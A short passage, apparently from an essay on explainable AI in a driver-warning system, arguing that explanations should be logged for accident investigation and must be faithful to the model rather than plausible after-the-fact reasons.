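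For accountability, recording the explanation matters more than displaying it. After an accident, investigators would want the images, the symbol probabilities, the state of the automaton and the version of the rule in use at the time. Software can store all of this without showing it to a busy operator. Showing it could harm the operator if the company later argues that the operator saw the reasons and should have known the warning was wrong.

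All of these uses require an explanation faithful to the model. If software writes a plausible reason after the forecast, an engineer may try to fix a fault the model doesn't have, and a driver may disprove a statement that played no part in the warning.
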